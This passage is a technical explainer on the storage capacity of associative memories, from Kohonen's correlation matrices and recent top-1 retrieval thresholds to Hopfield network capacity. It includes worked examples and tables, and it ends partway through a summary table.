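# Capacity limits of associative and holographic memories, and whether items stored in shared weights are individually encoded

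## Storing many items in the same numbers

An associative memory retrieves a stored item from a cue, which may be a fragment of the item or something stored with it, whereas an ordinary computer memory needs the item's address. Hopfield (1982), in *Neural networks and physical systems with emergent collective computational abilities*, gives the example of a memory that holds the journal reference "H. A. Kramers & G. H. Wannier Phys. Rev. 60, 252 (1941)". The cue "& Wannier, (1941)" might be enough to retrieve the whole reference, and an ideal memory could do so even with the misspelling "Vannier".

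Researchers have built mathematical models of associative and holographic memories since around 1970. In many of these models, all the items share one set of numbers, and researchers can calculate roughly how many items fit before retrieval breaks down. Large language models also answer many factual questions from one shared set of weights (the numbers adjusted during training). The question of whether an item that can be retrieved is also individually encoded therefore applies to them as well as to the older, much simpler models.

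Items in a filing cabinet are stored individually, because each has its own place. A computer's random-access memory works the same way. Kanerva (2025), in *Autonomous Learning with High-Dimensional Computing Architecture Similar to von Neumann's*, describes it as a sequence of numbered locations, where the number is the address and a new entry replaces whatever the location held. Emptying one location removes one item and leaves the others unchanged.

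The alternative is superposed storage, in which several items are stored in the same set of numbers. Hinton, McClelland and Rumelhart describe it in *Distributed Representations*, a 1986 chapter. Their items are patterns of activity over a group of simple neuron-like units, and the memory consists of the strengths of the connections between the units. To store an item, the network changes a very large number of strengths very slightly. Patterns that are not active "do not exist anywhere", they write, but the network can re-create them because the strengths have changed. Each strength helps store many patterns, so no pattern has a separate location in the memory.

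### Vectors that barely overlap

A vector is a list of numbers, and its dimension is the length of the list. You get the dot product of two vectors by multiplying them position by position and adding the results. For (1, 1, 1, 1) and (1, 1, 1, −1), the products are 1, 1, 1 and −1, so the dot product is 2. The dot product of (1, 1, 1, 1) with itself is 4. Two vectors are orthogonal when their dot product is zero, which in two or three dimensions means they are at right angles.

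A space of $D$ dimensions has room for only $D$ mutually orthogonal vectors, but when $D$ is large it has room for far more that are nearly orthogonal. If two vectors are filled with +1s and −1s by coin toss, their dot product is a sum of $D$ random signs, typically about $\sqrt{D}$ in size. That is $1/\sqrt{D}$ of the maximum, $D$, or a half in four dimensions and one hundredth in 10,000. *Fully Distributed Representation* (Kanerva, 1997) gives the equivalent result for bits, which is that two random 10,000-bit strings differ in half their positions on average, with a standard deviation of half a percentage point. The abundance of nearly orthogonal vectors is a major reason researchers in this field insist on high dimensions.

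Each item to be stored is a pair of vectors, a key that serves as the cue and a value that the memory should return in response. Their outer product is a grid of numbers with a column for each entry of the key and a row for each entry of the value. Each cell contains the product of its column's key entry and its row's value entry.

### Three pairs in twelve numbers

Kohonen (1972), in *Correlation Matrix Memories*, built a memory out of nothing else. Write $k_p$ for the key and $v_p$ for the value of pair number $p$. The memory is the sum of the outer products of all the pairs, and to read it one multiplies it by a key and divides by the key's dot product with itself:

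$$M = \sum_p v_p k_p^{T}, \qquad \hat{v} = \frac{M k}{k \cdot k}$$

Hebbian storage adds each pair's outer product to the weights, regardless of what they already hold. It is named after the psychologist Donald Hebb, who proposed that a connection between two nerve cells grows stronger when both are active together.

Here are two pairs small enough to check by hand. The first key is $k_1 = (1, 1, 1, 1)$ and its value is $v_1 = (1, 1, -1)$. The second key is $k_2 = (1, -1, 1, -1)$, with the value $v_2 = (1, -1, 1)$. The keys are orthogonal. Adding the two outer products gives

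$$M = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 0 & 2 & 0 \\ 0 & 2 & 0 & 2 \\ 0 & -2 & 0 & -2 \end{pmatrix}$$

To look up $k_1$, we multiply each row by it and add, which gives 4, 4, −4. Dividing by 4 gives (1, 1, −1), which is $v_1$. Looking up $k_2$ the same way gives $v_2$. Both results are exact, even though neither value is written anywhere in the grid.

Now add a third pair, with key $k_3 = (1, 1, 1, -1)$ and value $v_3 = (-1, 1, 1)$. This key is not orthogonal to the others. Its dot product with each of them is 2, half the maximum, which (as the coin-tossing estimate says) is nothing unusual in four dimensions. The grid is no bigger than before:

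$$M = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & -1 & 1 & 1 \\ 1 & 3 & 1 & 1 \\ 1 & -1 & 1 & -3 \end{pmatrix}$$

Substituting the sum of outer products into the formula for reading shows what will come out:

$$\hat{v} = v_r + \sum_{p \neq r} \frac{k_p \cdot k_r}{k_r \cdot k_r}\, v_p$$

The first term is the signal, the value that belongs to the key $k_r$. The remaining terms are what Kohonen called crosstalk. Each of the other values is added to the output in proportion to the overlap between its key and $k_r$. If all the keys are orthogonal, the crosstalk is zero. The table below shows the numbers for the three-pair grid. Its last column gives the dot product of the output with each of the three possible values, which measures how well they match.

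| Key | Signal | Crosstalk | Output | Match with $v_1$, $v_2$, $v_3$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $k_1$ | (1, 1, −1) | (−0.5, 0.5, 0.5) | (0.5, 1.5, −0.5) | **2.5**, −1.5, 0.5 |
| $k_2$ | (1, −1, 1) | (−0.5, 0.5, 0.5) | (0.5, −0.5, 1.5) | −1.5, **2.5**, 0.5 |
| $k_3$ | (−1, 1, 1) | (1, 0, 0) | (0, 1, 1) | 0, 0, **2** |

No output is exactly right any more. With $k_3$ the crosstalk has wiped out the first entry of the answer altogether. And yet every key still picks out its own value, because the right candidate matches better than the other two. This criterion, that the right value must beat every other candidate in a fixed list, is called top-1 retrieval. It asks for much less than an accurate copy. It also needs the list, which many of these systems keep as a separate clean-up memory that replaces a noisy output by its nearest candidate. (The list itself may well be a filing cabinet, with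 one place per value.)

With random keys of dimension 10,000, each leak would be about one hundredth of the signal instead of half, and the leaks would partly cancel because their signs are random. Their total still grows as more pairs are stored, and with enough pairs it obscures the signal.

Kohonen also tried the idea on a computer, using patterns on a retina of 140 points, with each pattern serving as its own key. A full grid would have needed 19,600 entries, but he used only 4,000 randomly wired connections and superimposed two patterns on them. A key that resembled one of the patterns retrieved it with some portions missing, because so much of the grid was absent. Two patterns are a very light load, so the trial is weak evidence about capacity limits. But it does show that leaving out most of the grid degrades an item without deleting it, which would be surprising if the item were stored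 in any particular entry.

Crosstalk can also be useful. Hinton and colleagues give the example of a network that learns that chimpanzees like onions. If gorillas have a similar activity pattern, the same weight change makes the network more likely to link gorillas with onions, without anyone programming that inference. This effect is interference when the items are unrelated and generalization when they really are similar. Perfectly orthogonal keys would eliminate both.

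### Four families of memory

When Kohonen was writing, several people had proposed using optical holography to search stored information by association, and some suspected that biological memory worked like a hologram. He proposed a matrix that had similar properties, including tolerance of damage, but needed no optics. Memories of this type are now called linear associators.

Hopfield pointed out that, because these memories are linear, a cue made of 60% of one key and 40% of another produces the same mixture of the two values. In the two-pair grid above, $0.6k_1 + 0.4k_2$ gives (1, 0.2, −0.2), which is neither $v_1$ nor $v_2$. His 1982 network also used a sum of outer products, with each pattern paired with itself, but its units are either on or off and keep adjusting to one another until the pattern stops changing. Given a mixed cue, it will, with high probability, settle on the stronger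 of the two memories.

Tony Plate's holographic reduced representations, which Kanerva traces to a 1991 paper, store key-value pairs in a vector instead of a matrix. They combine each key and value into a vector no longer than either, so a whole collection of pairs can be added into one vector. The latest family, modern Hopfield networks, began with 2016 work by Dmitry Krotov and Hopfield. These networks respond much more sharply to the stored pattern nearest the cue and can hold far more patterns for the same number of units.

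The families differ in how fully their items share numbers. In his thesis *Distributed Representation* (1989), the philosopher Tim van Gelder described superposition as representing several contents over the same space, and called it the essence of distributed representation. In a 1991 paper, summarized in LibreTexts' *Local versus Distributed Representations*, he added that superposition comes in degrees, since a system may use only some of its resources for any one item.

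The small grid is at one extreme of sharing, because every pair changes all twelve numbers. A filing cabinet, which keeps each item in its own place, is at the other. Kanerva's sparse distributed memory is in between. It has locations with fixed addresses, like a computer's, but it adds each new vector to every location whose address resembles the cue. These are many locations, but only a tiny fraction of the total. As van Gelder notes, the amount of sharing also depends on what one counts as a resource.

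### Weights and passing activity

Items can share numbers in the weights, which persist, or in the activity, which lasts only until the next input arrives. In the example, the grid $M$ is the weights, and the keys and outputs are activity.

Superposition in activity is easiest to see in Kanerva's 1997 paper. A conventional record for a man called Pat Smith might put his name in bits 1 to 60, his sex in bit 61 and his age in the last seven. Kanerva instead encodes each fact as a string of 10,000 bits and merges the three strings by majority vote at each position. A bit from one string is outvoted only when both the others disagree with it, which happens a quarter of the time. The merged string therefore matches each of its parts in about 75% of positions, against about 50% for an unrelated string, and with strings this long, a gap that large will not arise by chance. Every bit of the merged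 string carries some information about all three facts. Frady, Kleyko and Sommer (2017) study such vectors in general in *Theory of the superposition principle for randomized connectionist representations in neural networks*. They find that large sets of symbols can share one activity vector and still be retrieved individually, with crosstalk again limiting accuracy.

A network can store items in the same weights without activating them together. In the simplest scheme that Hinton and colleagues discuss, the patterns for "chimpanzee" and "onion" use the same units, but only one is active at a time. The network uses the same connection strengths for everything it has learned.

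The distinction needs care because researchers who examine trained neural networks mostly use "superposition" to describe activity. The Alignment Forum post *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* defines it as a network representing more features than it has neurons, using nearly orthogonal directions for sparse features (each is absent most of the time). Olah (2023), in *Distributed Representations*, narrows the word further, reserving it for codes that pack in more features than there are neurons. If one neuron stands for "red" and another for "circle", the "red" neuron serves every red object, but Olah calls this composition because each neuron still has one meaning. LibreTexts does count shared features as superposition. This disagreement is partly about terminology, but a number can serve many items either because they have a property in common or only because they were added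 together. The grid above involves only addition. Its top-left entry is 1 because 1 + 1 − 1 = 1, and it doesn't represent anything the three pairs share.

Anyone who has the third pair's key and value can subtract their outer product and recover the two-pair grid exactly, as if that pair were a removable part. But storing a different set of pairs would produce the same two-pair grid: the key (1, 0, 1, 0) with the value (2, 0, 0), and the key (0, 1, 0, 1) with the value (0, 2, −2). No one can therefore tell from the twelve numbers alone which pairs were stored. An item is separately retrievable if the right cue returns it in preference to the others, and all three pairs passed that test. It is separately stored if some identifiable component of the memory corresponds to it and could be removed while the rest stayed. The question is whether a memory that can return an item alone also stores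 it separately.

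## How many associations one matrix can hold

In the worked example, the matrix with three pairs returned no value exactly, but each correct value still scored higher than the other candidates. The capacity of a matrix depends heavily on whether retrieval must return an exact copy or only rank the correct value first. To quantify the difference, let all keys and values have dimension $d$, so that the matrix has $d^2$ entries, and let $n$ be the number of pairs.

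### Returning the value itself

Orthogonal keys give exact recovery, but in $d$ dimensions they run out at $d$ items.

No matrix can return more than $d$ arbitrary values exactly, because among any $d+1$ keys, at least one is a weighted sum of the others. Suppose that key is $0.3k_1 + 0.7k_2$. Multiplying by a matrix preserves weighted sums, so the output for that key has to be $0.3v_1 + 0.7v_2$, whatever value we wanted to store with it.

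Random keys do worse than this under Hebbian storage. If every vector has a length of about 1, then when one value is retrieved, each of the others leaks into the output at about $1/\sqrt{d}$ of its length. The leaks point in unrelated directions, so they add up like the steps of a random walk, and $n$ stored pairs produce a total error of about $\sqrt{n/d}$. For $d = 1000$, the error is one tenth as long as the signal with ten stored pairs and as long as the signal with a thousand. The number of pairs that can be stored with a given small error is therefore a fixed fraction of $d$.

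### Picking the value from a list

For top-1 retrieval, we score each of the $n$ values by its dot product with the output and pick the highest. The right value scores about 1. For a wrong candidate $v_j$, each stored pair contributes

$$(k_p \cdot k_r)(v_p \cdot v_j),$$

which is a product of two numbers of size $1/\sqrt{d}$, and so has size $1/d$. Adding $n$ of these with random signs gives about $\sqrt{n}/d$.

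That is smaller than the error in the output vector by a factor of $\sqrt{d}$, because the error spreads over all $d$ dimensions and a comparison with one candidate includes only the part that lies along that candidate. The output can therefore be mostly noise and still identify the right value, as the table shows for $d = 1000$. The table's last column estimates the strongest of the $n$ wrong candidates, using the standard result that the largest of $n$ random numbers from a bell curve is about $\sqrt{2\log n}$ times their typical size (all logarithms here are natural).

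| Stored pairs | Error in the output vector | Typical wrong score | Strongest wrong score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.32 | 0.010 | 0.03 |
| 1,000 | 1.0 | 0.032 | 0.12 |
| 13,200 | 3.6 | 0.115 | 0.50 |
| 46,500 | 6.8 | 0.216 | 1.00 |

With 13,200 pairs stored, the noise in the output vector is more than three times as long as the signal, but the highest-scoring wrong candidate gets only half the right one's usual score.

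*Understanding Factual Recall in Transformers via Associative Memories* (Nichani, Lee and Bietti, 2024) proves this for keys and values that are random vectors of length 1. Its Theorem 1 states that if no two keys share a value, and $d^2$ exceeds $n$ by a factor of some power of $\log n$, then with high probability there is a matrix that ranks the right value first for all $n$ keys. The plain Hebbian sum is such a matrix. One step of gradient descent (the usual training method, which adjusts the weights to reduce an error) produces exactly this sum if the error measure is simple enough. A version with coarsely rounded entries also works, so the capacity does not come from storing information in later decimal places.

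They attribute the jump from order $d$ to order $d^2$ to the fixed list of candidates. They also note that the jump would be impossible with orthogonal vectors, which allow a capacity of at most $d$. Storing more than $d$ keys therefore requires accepting the small overlaps that cause crosstalk.

The condition that no two keys share a value (mathematicians call such a mapping injective) matters because, as Nichani and colleagues warn, capacity may be as low as $d$ without it. A table of countries and their capitals satisfies the condition, but a table of people and their countries of birth does not, because many people are born in the same country. To see how shared values can limit capacity, suppose there are only two values, $v_1$ and $v_2$. The memory picks $v_1$ whenever $(v_1 - v_2)^T M k$ is positive. Whatever the matrix $M$ is, $(v_1 - v_2)^T M$ is a single list of $d$ numbers that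 has to separate all the keys into two groups. A result that goes back to Thomas Cover in 1965 shows that it can do this for a number of random keys proportional to $d$, but not for more.

They also trained matrices of various sizes on random pairs and recorded the largest number of pairs for which at least 99% of the keys retrieved the right value. This number grew as the theory predicts, with $d^2$ proportional to $n \log n$.

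However, a figure of order $d^2$ counts only the matrix, not the key and value vectors. For $d = 1000$, the matrix has a million entries, while a list of 46,500 candidate values has 46.5 million, and the keys have another 46.5 million. The matrix stores only the pairing of keys with values that are stored elsewhere. Nichani and colleagues defend leaving the vectors out of the count by treating them as shared across a larger network, in which the matrix does one of several jobs. That is reasonable for a language model, which uses its word vectors in everything it does, but it would be much less reasonable for a memory that had to supply its own list of values.

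### The cost of coming first

The theorem leaves open how much the logarithm costs. Barnfield, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Sharp Capacity Thresholds in Linear Associative Memory*, determined it for random keys and values whose entries follow a bell curve. The threshold for top-1 retrieval is

$$d^2 = 2n\log n.$$

If $d^2/(n \log n)$ stays above 2 as the memory grows, then with high probability some matrix retrieves all $n$ items. If it stays below 2, no matrix does, even one computed with full knowledge of every pair. An earlier version of the paper only conjectured the constant 2.

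The last column of the table contains the heuristic behind the formula. The right value scores about 1, and the highest-scoring wrong value scores about $\sqrt{n}/d$ times $\sqrt{2\log n}$. Setting the two scores equal gives $d^2 = 2n\log n$. The logarithm enters because the right value has to score higher than every wrong value, and the highest wrong score tends to rise with the number of wrong values.

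Giorlandino, Goldt and Maillard (2026), in *Factual recall in linear associative memories*, found the same threshold at the same time by a different method. They start from a simplified problem in which each key has a separate list of candidates. A matrix chosen without looking at the pairs would then rank the right value first with probability $1/n$ for each key, and for all $n$ keys with probability $n^{-n}$, or $e^{-n\log n}$. Getting all $n$ right therefore takes on the order of $n\log n$ adjustable entries, and the matrix has $d^2$, so $n\log n$ can be at most of order $d^2$. This argument gives the scale of the threshold but not the factor of 2, which they obtained with methods from statistical physics and later proved. Barnfield and colleagues proved the same threshold for a shared list, so the simplification doesn't change it.

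The impossibility half of the theorem has to rule out every matrix. A working matrix must give the right value a higher score than each wrong value, so all of these score differences must be positive. Barnfield and colleagues prove that once $n$ is past the threshold, there are, with high probability, positive multipliers that make the weighted sum of the differences zero for every matrix. No working matrix can then exist, because positive numbers cannot add up to zero.

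For $d = 1000$ the formula requires $n \log n$ to be 500,000, which gives about 46,500 pairs. Picking one value out of 46,500 takes about 15.5 bits, so at this load the matrix holds roughly 0.72 bits for each of its million entries.

The figure of 46,500 is probably too low. The theorem describes the limit of very large memories, and both groups found that trained matrices of moderate size hold more than it predicts. Barnfield and colleagues conjecture that a better formula is

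$$d^2 \approx n\,(2\log n - 3\log\log n),$$

which would raise the estimate for $d = 1000$ to about 66,700. They derived the correction from a simpler model with independent scores, and then compared it with matrices that they had trained at seven different dimensions. The simulations gave a coefficient of −2.97 where the conjecture has −3. That is good support, but the formula still omits smaller terms, and at this size those could shift the answer noticeably. Even at 66,700, the memory would hold about 67 times as many pairs as it has dimensions.

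### Hebbian storage and the best matrix

The Hebbian sum does not reach this threshold. Barnfield and colleagues prove that Hebbian storage retrieves every item if $d^2/(n\log n)$ stays above 8, which for $d = 1000$ means about 13,200 pairs. A given wrong value beats the right one with probability about $e^{-d^2/4n}$, and there are about $n^2$ such comparisons. The product of the two is the expected number of errors, which shrinks to zero when the ratio stays above 8.

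This is four times as demanding as the optimum because crosstalk affects the right value's score as well as its competitors' scores. A typical right value scores 1, but the lowest right-value score among $n$ keys is only about $1 - \sqrt{2n\log n}/d$. Retrieval can start to fail when this lowest score equals the strongest competitor's score, which happens at one half, the third row of the table.

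Barnfield and colleagues add that 8 cannot be improved for Hebbian storage, though they give no proof. Giorlandino and colleagues get the same number from a heuristic that treats all the scores as independent, and their simulations fit it. So 8 is very likely the true threshold, but the published proof shows only that it suffices.

Just past this threshold, the Hebbian matrix fails on very few items. Under the bell-curve approximation, fewer than one key in a hundred misses its value with 20,000 pairs and $d = 1000$. Barnfield and colleagues use this to build a matrix that reaches the optimum. They set aside a small share of the dimensions and store all the pairs by the Hebbian rule in the rest. For each key whose correct value doesn't score highest by a wide enough margin, they then add one more outer product in the reserved dimensions, weighted by how far the key falls short. These corrections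 cause little crosstalk because so few keys need one. But whether an item gets a correction, and how large it is, depends on all the other items in the memory.

Giorlandino and colleagues plotted the scores in trained matrices with $d = 150$. The wrong scores followed the same bell curve at every load they tried, so training had not pushed them down, but it had changed the right scores. In a Hebbian matrix, the right scores scatter as widely as the wrong ones, so some items win by far more than they need to while others lose. In a trained matrix below capacity, the right scores cluster just above the level that the strongest competitor reaches. Training in effect lowers the right scores that were higher than necessary and raises those that were too low.

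The same paper analyzes capacity when the matrix must be a product of two thinner ones, as in a network with a narrow middle layer. The inner width of the product limits its rank, the number of independent directions in its output. The largest possible load, $n\log n/d^2$, is 0.50 at full rank, 0.46 at half rank and 0.31 at a quarter, so the upper half of the rank evidently adds little. For a shared list of candidates, Giorlandino and colleagues prove that these loads are attainable, but whether some reduced-rank matrix could do better is an open problem.

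### Near the top of the list

If $n$ grows in proportion to $d^2$, without the logarithm, top-1 retrieval of all items becomes impossible, but the right value can still score higher than most of its competitors. Barnfield and colleagues study a weaker requirement, under which the right value must score higher than the average of its strongest competitors, say the top 15% of them. This guarantees it a place in the top 15%. They use the average, instead of requiring only a place in the top 15%, because it makes the best matrix much easier to find and analyze.

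Their formula gives a critical load of $0.294d^2$ for 15%, or about 294,000 items for $d = 1000$. Averaging over the top 1% lowers it to about 123,000. Up to the critical load, training can satisfy the requirement for all but a vanishing share of the keys.

At a load of $0.28d^2$, in the limit of large $d$, the guarantee is only that training places the right value at or above roughly the 95th percentile. With 280,000 candidates, that can leave 15,000 ahead of it. Such a ranking would be useless as a final answer, but Barnfield and colleagues suggest that it is useful as an intermediate step, when a later stage of a network will narrow the list down.

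Compared with Hebbian storage, training again lowers the typical item's rank somewhat but leaves almost no items that rank badly. By their approximation for the Hebbian matrix at this load, the right value for a typical key ranks at the 97th percentile, higher than for most keys in the trained matrix, but for one key in twenty it ranks below the 60th. Which matrix has the better memory depends on whether one cares about the typical item or about all of them.

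### Correcting for the other keys

All these figures assume random vectors. Stored items often resemble one another, which greatly reduces Hebbian capacity. *Computational models of learning and synaptic plasticity* (2024) describes an extreme case in Hopfield's network, where patterns that overlap because they are all biased towards one of the two unit states can be stored only up to a constant number, however many units the network has. *Hopfield Networks as Models of Emergent Function in Biology* (2025) traces the problem to network states that match several stored patterns at once, where the patterns pull the network in different directions.

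At least one kind of correlation does not reduce the capacity of the best possible matrix. Giorlandino and colleagues point out that if the random vectors vary more in some directions than in others, the threshold stays the same, because a suitable matrix can compensate for the uneven variation. The Hebbian sum cannot be adjusted to do this.

An older remedy is the pseudo-inverse rule, which uses the overlaps between the keys to cancel the crosstalk. Put the keys side by side as the columns of a matrix $K$ and the values as the columns of $V$. The rule is

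$$M = V\,(K^{T}K)^{-1}K^{T}.$$

The middle part of the formula is the inverse of $K^TK$, the matrix of dot products between all pairs of keys. If the keys are orthogonal and have length 1, $K^TK$ is the identity matrix, and the formula reduces to the Hebbian sum.

For the three pairs in the worked example, the pseudo-inverse rule gives

$$M = \begin{pmatrix} 0.5 & -1 & 0.5 & 1 \\ 0 & 1 & 0 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 & 0 & -1 \end{pmatrix}$$

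Multiplying this by $k_1 = (1, 1, 1, 1)$ gives $v_1 = (1, 1, −1)$, and the other two keys also return their values exactly.

The matrix is still a sum of outer products, one per pair, but each product uses a corrected version of the key. The corrected version of $k_1$ is (0.25, 0, 0.25, 0.5). Its dot product is 1 with $k_1$ and 0 with $k_2$ and $k_3$, so $k_1$ retrieves the first value in full, and that value adds nothing to what the other keys retrieve.

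Such corrected keys exist as long as no key is a weighted sum of the others, so the rule stores up to $d$ pairs and is subject to the limit on exact recovery. *Long Sequence Hopfield Memory* (2023) applies the rule to sequences by making each pattern's value the next pattern. The rule recalls the whole sequence perfectly if no pattern is a weighted sum of the others. Random patterns of +1s and −1s almost certainly meet this condition in a large network if there are fewer patterns than dimensions.

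Close to the limit, small errors in the cue can prevent exact recovery. The corrected key uses only the part of the original key that is perpendicular to all the others, and this part is small when the keys are random and $n$ is near $d$. The rule has to magnify it, which also magnifies any error in the cue. With 990 random keys in 1,000 dimensions, a small error in the cue grows roughly tenfold in the output. *Daydreaming Hopfield Networks and their surprising effectiveness on correlated data* (2024) describes the corresponding result for Hopfield networks, where retrieval at full load works only if the cue is already perfect.

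With more than $d$ random keys, the pseudo-inverse rule naturally extends to choosing the matrix with the smallest total squared error. This reduces the typical crosstalk in a score from about $\sqrt{n}/d$ to about $\sqrt{n-d}/d$, as if $d$ of the items had stopped interfering. The reduction is large at $n = 1.2d$ but only 4% at $n = 13d$. The pseudo-inverse rule is therefore useful for getting accurate copies of a modest number of items or for handling similar keys, but it doesn't explain how a matrix's capacity can rise from 13,200 random pairs to 46,500.

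Unlike Hebbian storage, the rule needs all the keys at once. *Daydreaming Hopfield Networks* counts it as a drawback that storing one more example means repeating the calculation from scratch. In the worked example, adding the third pair changes the corrected version of $k_1$ from (0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25) to (0.25, 0, 0.25, 0.5), although $k_1$ and $v_1$ stay the same. The first pair's contribution to the matrix therefore can't be calculated from that pair alone, which complicates any claim that the contribution belongs to that item.

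## Hopfield networks: memories as stable states

The matrices described so far produce their output in one multiplication, and if the output is noisy, it has to be compared with a list of candidates. Hopfield's 1982 network instead feeds each output back in as its next input until nothing changes, without using a list. The stored items are ideally the states in which it stops.

The network consists of $d$ units, each of which is either +1 or −1. A pattern is a list of $d$ such values, and it serves as both key and value. If $x_i^p$ is the value of unit $i$ in pattern $p$, the Hebbian weight between units $i$ and $j$ is

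$$W_{ij} = \frac{1}{d}\sum_p x_i^p x_j^p, \qquad W_{ii} = 0$$

This is the sum of outer products again, divided by $d$, with zeros on the diagonal so that no unit connects to itself. Each stored pattern raises the weight between two units by $1/d$ if they have the same value in that pattern and lowers it by $1/d$ if they differ.

To retrieve a pattern, we set the units to the cue and then update them one at a time in random order. Updating unit $i$ means adding up its weighted inputs and giving the unit the sign of the total:

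$$h_i = \sum_j W_{ij}s_j, \qquad s_i \leftarrow \mathrm{sign}(h_i)$$

Here $s_j$ is the current value of unit $j$. A state is stable if every unit already has the sign of its input.

Hopfield used units with the values 1 and 0. He noted that switching to +1 and −1 lets the network store twice as many patterns at the same accuracy, and most later analyses use those values.

### Why the updates come to an end

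Hopfield's proof that the network settles uses a single number for each state, which he called the energy by analogy with magnetism:

$$E = -\frac{1}{2}\sum_{i \neq j} W_{ij}s_i s_j$$

When unit $i$ flips, the energy changes by $2s_ih_i$, where $s_i$ is the value before the flip. A unit flips only if its value and its input have opposite signs, so every flip lowers the energy. The network can therefore never return to an earlier state, and because there are only $2^d$ states, it must eventually stop changing.

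*Memory as an Energy Landscape* (Dehghani, 2026) states that the proof requires the weight from $i$ to $j$ to equal the weight from $j$ to $i$, and the units to update one at a time. If two units with a negative weight between them start in the same state and update simultaneously, both will flip back and forth forever. The proof establishes only that the final state has lower energy than any state one flip away. It doesn't identify which state that will be.

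That the stored patterns tend to be such states is easier to see if we write the energy in terms of overlaps. Let $m_p$ be the dot product of the current state with pattern $p$, divided by $d$, so that it is 1 at the pattern itself and near 0 for an unrelated state. Apart from a constant,

$$E = -\frac{d}{2}\sum_p m_p^2$$

A large overlap with one pattern therefore means low energy. Because the overlaps are squared, each pattern and its negative have the same energy. A mixture that overlaps moderately with several patterns can also be stable, even though it was never stored.

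Suppose a network stores the first two keys from the worked example, (1, 1, 1, 1) and (1, −1, 1, −1). The patterns reinforce each other in the weight between units 1 and 3 and the weight between units 2 and 4, so both weights are ½. They cancel in all the other weights, which are zero. The stable states are therefore those in which unit 1 equals unit 3 and unit 2 equals unit 4. These are the two patterns and their negatives, all with energy −1.

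When the network starts from (1, 1, 1, −1), which has energy 0, units 2 and 4 have opposite values. Whichever updates first takes the other's value. The network stops at the first pattern if unit 4 updates first and at the second if unit 2 does. Both patterns are stable, but this cue, which differs from each in one unit, retrieves one or the other by chance.

### Crosstalk at a single unit

In a larger network with random patterns, we can estimate how often a unit goes wrong. Put the network exactly in pattern $r$ and multiply the input to unit $i$ by the value that the unit ought to have:

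$$x_i^r h_i \approx 1 + \frac{1}{d}\sum_{p \neq r}\sum_{j \neq i} x_i^r x_i^p x_j^p x_j^r$$

The 1 is the signal from pattern $r$. The double sum is the crosstalk, and it adds up about $nd$ random signs, where $n$ is the number of patterns. Its typical size after division by $d$ is $\sqrt{n/d}$, just as for the error in the output of a linear associator. The unit flips to the wrong value if the crosstalk is below −1. With the crosstalk treated as a bell curve, the probability of that is

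$$P \approx \Phi\left(-\sqrt{d/n}\right)$$

where $\Phi(-z)$ is the chance of landing more than $z$ standard deviations below the mean. For $d = 1000$ and 100 patterns, $P$ is about 0.0008, or slightly less than one wrong unit per pattern.

Hopfield made the same estimate for his 1-and-0 units. With 10 patterns in 100 units, he got an error probability of 0.0091 per unit, which implies that about 40% of the patterns should be free of errors. In his simulation, 60% were. He also tried keeping only the sign of each weight, which multiplies the ratio of signal to crosstalk by $\sqrt{2/\pi}$. Nine patterns then caused about as many errors as twelve had with the full weights, so the signs alone preserve most of the network's capacity.

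### Four answers to one question

The error probability leads directly to the first two capacity results. A pattern has $d$ units, so the expected number of wrong ones is roughly $d\,e^{-d/2n}$ (ignoring factors that matter less than the exponential). For this to shrink to zero as the network grows, $n$ must stay below

$$\frac{d}{2\log d}$$

If every unit has to be right in all the patterns at once, we also have to multiply the expected number by $n$. Since $n$ is nearly proportional to $d$, this adds a second factor of $d$, and the limit drops by half, to $d/(4\log d)$. Robert McEliece and co-authors (1987) derived both limits rigorously in *The capacity of the Hopfield associative memory*, using techniques from coding theory. The larger limit applies if most of the patterns have to be recoverable without error, and the smaller one applies if all of them do.

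Hopfield himself reported, from simulations with 30 and 100 units, that about $0.15d$ patterns can be stored before errors in recall become severe. For very large networks, this conflicts with $d/(2\log d)$ if both describe the same thing, because $d/(2\log d)$ shrinks toward zero as a fraction of $d$.

Amit, Gutfreund and Sompolinsky (1985), in *Storing Infinite Numbers of Patterns in a Spin-Glass Model of Neural Networks*, resolved the discrepancy. Using methods developed for disordered magnets, they calculated where a large network settles when it starts near a stored pattern. Up to a load of $n = 0.138d$, there is a stable state that almost coincides with the pattern. At the limit itself, about 1.5% of the units are wrong, and at lower loads the fraction is approximately

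$$\sqrt{\frac{n}{2\pi d}}\;e^{-d/2n}$$

At a load of $0.1d$, slightly less than one unit in a thousand is wrong, which is about one unit in a network of 1,000 and about 850 in a network of a million. This load suits both networks equally well if a small, fixed percentage of errors is acceptable, but perfect recall requires the load to be a smaller fraction of $d$ as the network grows. Amit and colleagues recovered the limit $d/(2\log d)$ from their formula by requiring the total number of errors to vanish.

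(Hopfield's figure fits theirs less well than it seems to. His simulations used 1 and 0, theirs is for +1 and −1, and he was working with networks too small to have a sharp limit.)

The calculation relies on the replica method, which was not rigorous, and on a simplifying assumption that Amit and colleagues knew to be wrong at the lowest temperatures, though they expected the correction to be small. Dehghani quotes later work that puts the limit at 0.1382 with the correction and 0.1379 without it.

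The results above are for Hebbian weights. In the late 1980s, Elizabeth Gardner asked how many random patterns the best possible weights could keep stable, and found that the limit is $2d$. She calculated what share of all possible weight settings keeps every pattern stable, then found the load at which that share reaches zero.

Cover's result about separating keys into two groups gives the same number, because each unit has to sort the patterns into two groups based on the other $d-1$ units. When there are twice as many patterns as inputs, a unit can produce half of all possible groupings. In a large network, this share falls from nearly all to nearly none in a narrow range around that point. With 1,000 units, every unit can almost certainly produce the grouping it needs for 1,800 patterns, but hardly any can for 2,200.

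Yaser Abu-Mostafa and Jeannine St. Jacques had proved in 1985 that a Hopfield network can store at most $d$ arbitrary patterns. This is half of Gardner's figure, though both results allow any weights. Their bound is lower because it requires that every set of that many patterns be storable, including sets chosen to be hard to store.

We can build such a set from $d$ patterns by choosing the values of unit 1. This unit receives input from only $d-1$ other units, so some weighted sum of the $d$ input vectors, with coefficients not all zero, must be zero. In each pattern, we give unit 1 the sign of that pattern's coefficient. If the network's weights gave unit 1 the right sign every time, the same weighted sum of its total inputs would be positive, but it has to be zero. An adjustable threshold for each unit adds one more parameter and raises the limit from $d-1$ to $d$. Random patterns hardly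 ever have signs that match in this way, which is why a typical set can be twice as large.

The bound is also only an upper limit. Even two patterns can't both be stable if they differ in only one unit, because that unit receives the same input in both.

Here are the figures for a network of 1,000 units.

| Requirement | Weights | Limit | Patterns for $d = 1000$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| All random patterns exactly right | Hebbian | $d/(4\log d)$ | 36 |
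| A given random pattern exactly right | Hebbian | $d/(2\log d)$ | 72 |
| Stable state with up to about 1.5% wrong | Hebbian | $0.138d$ | 138 |
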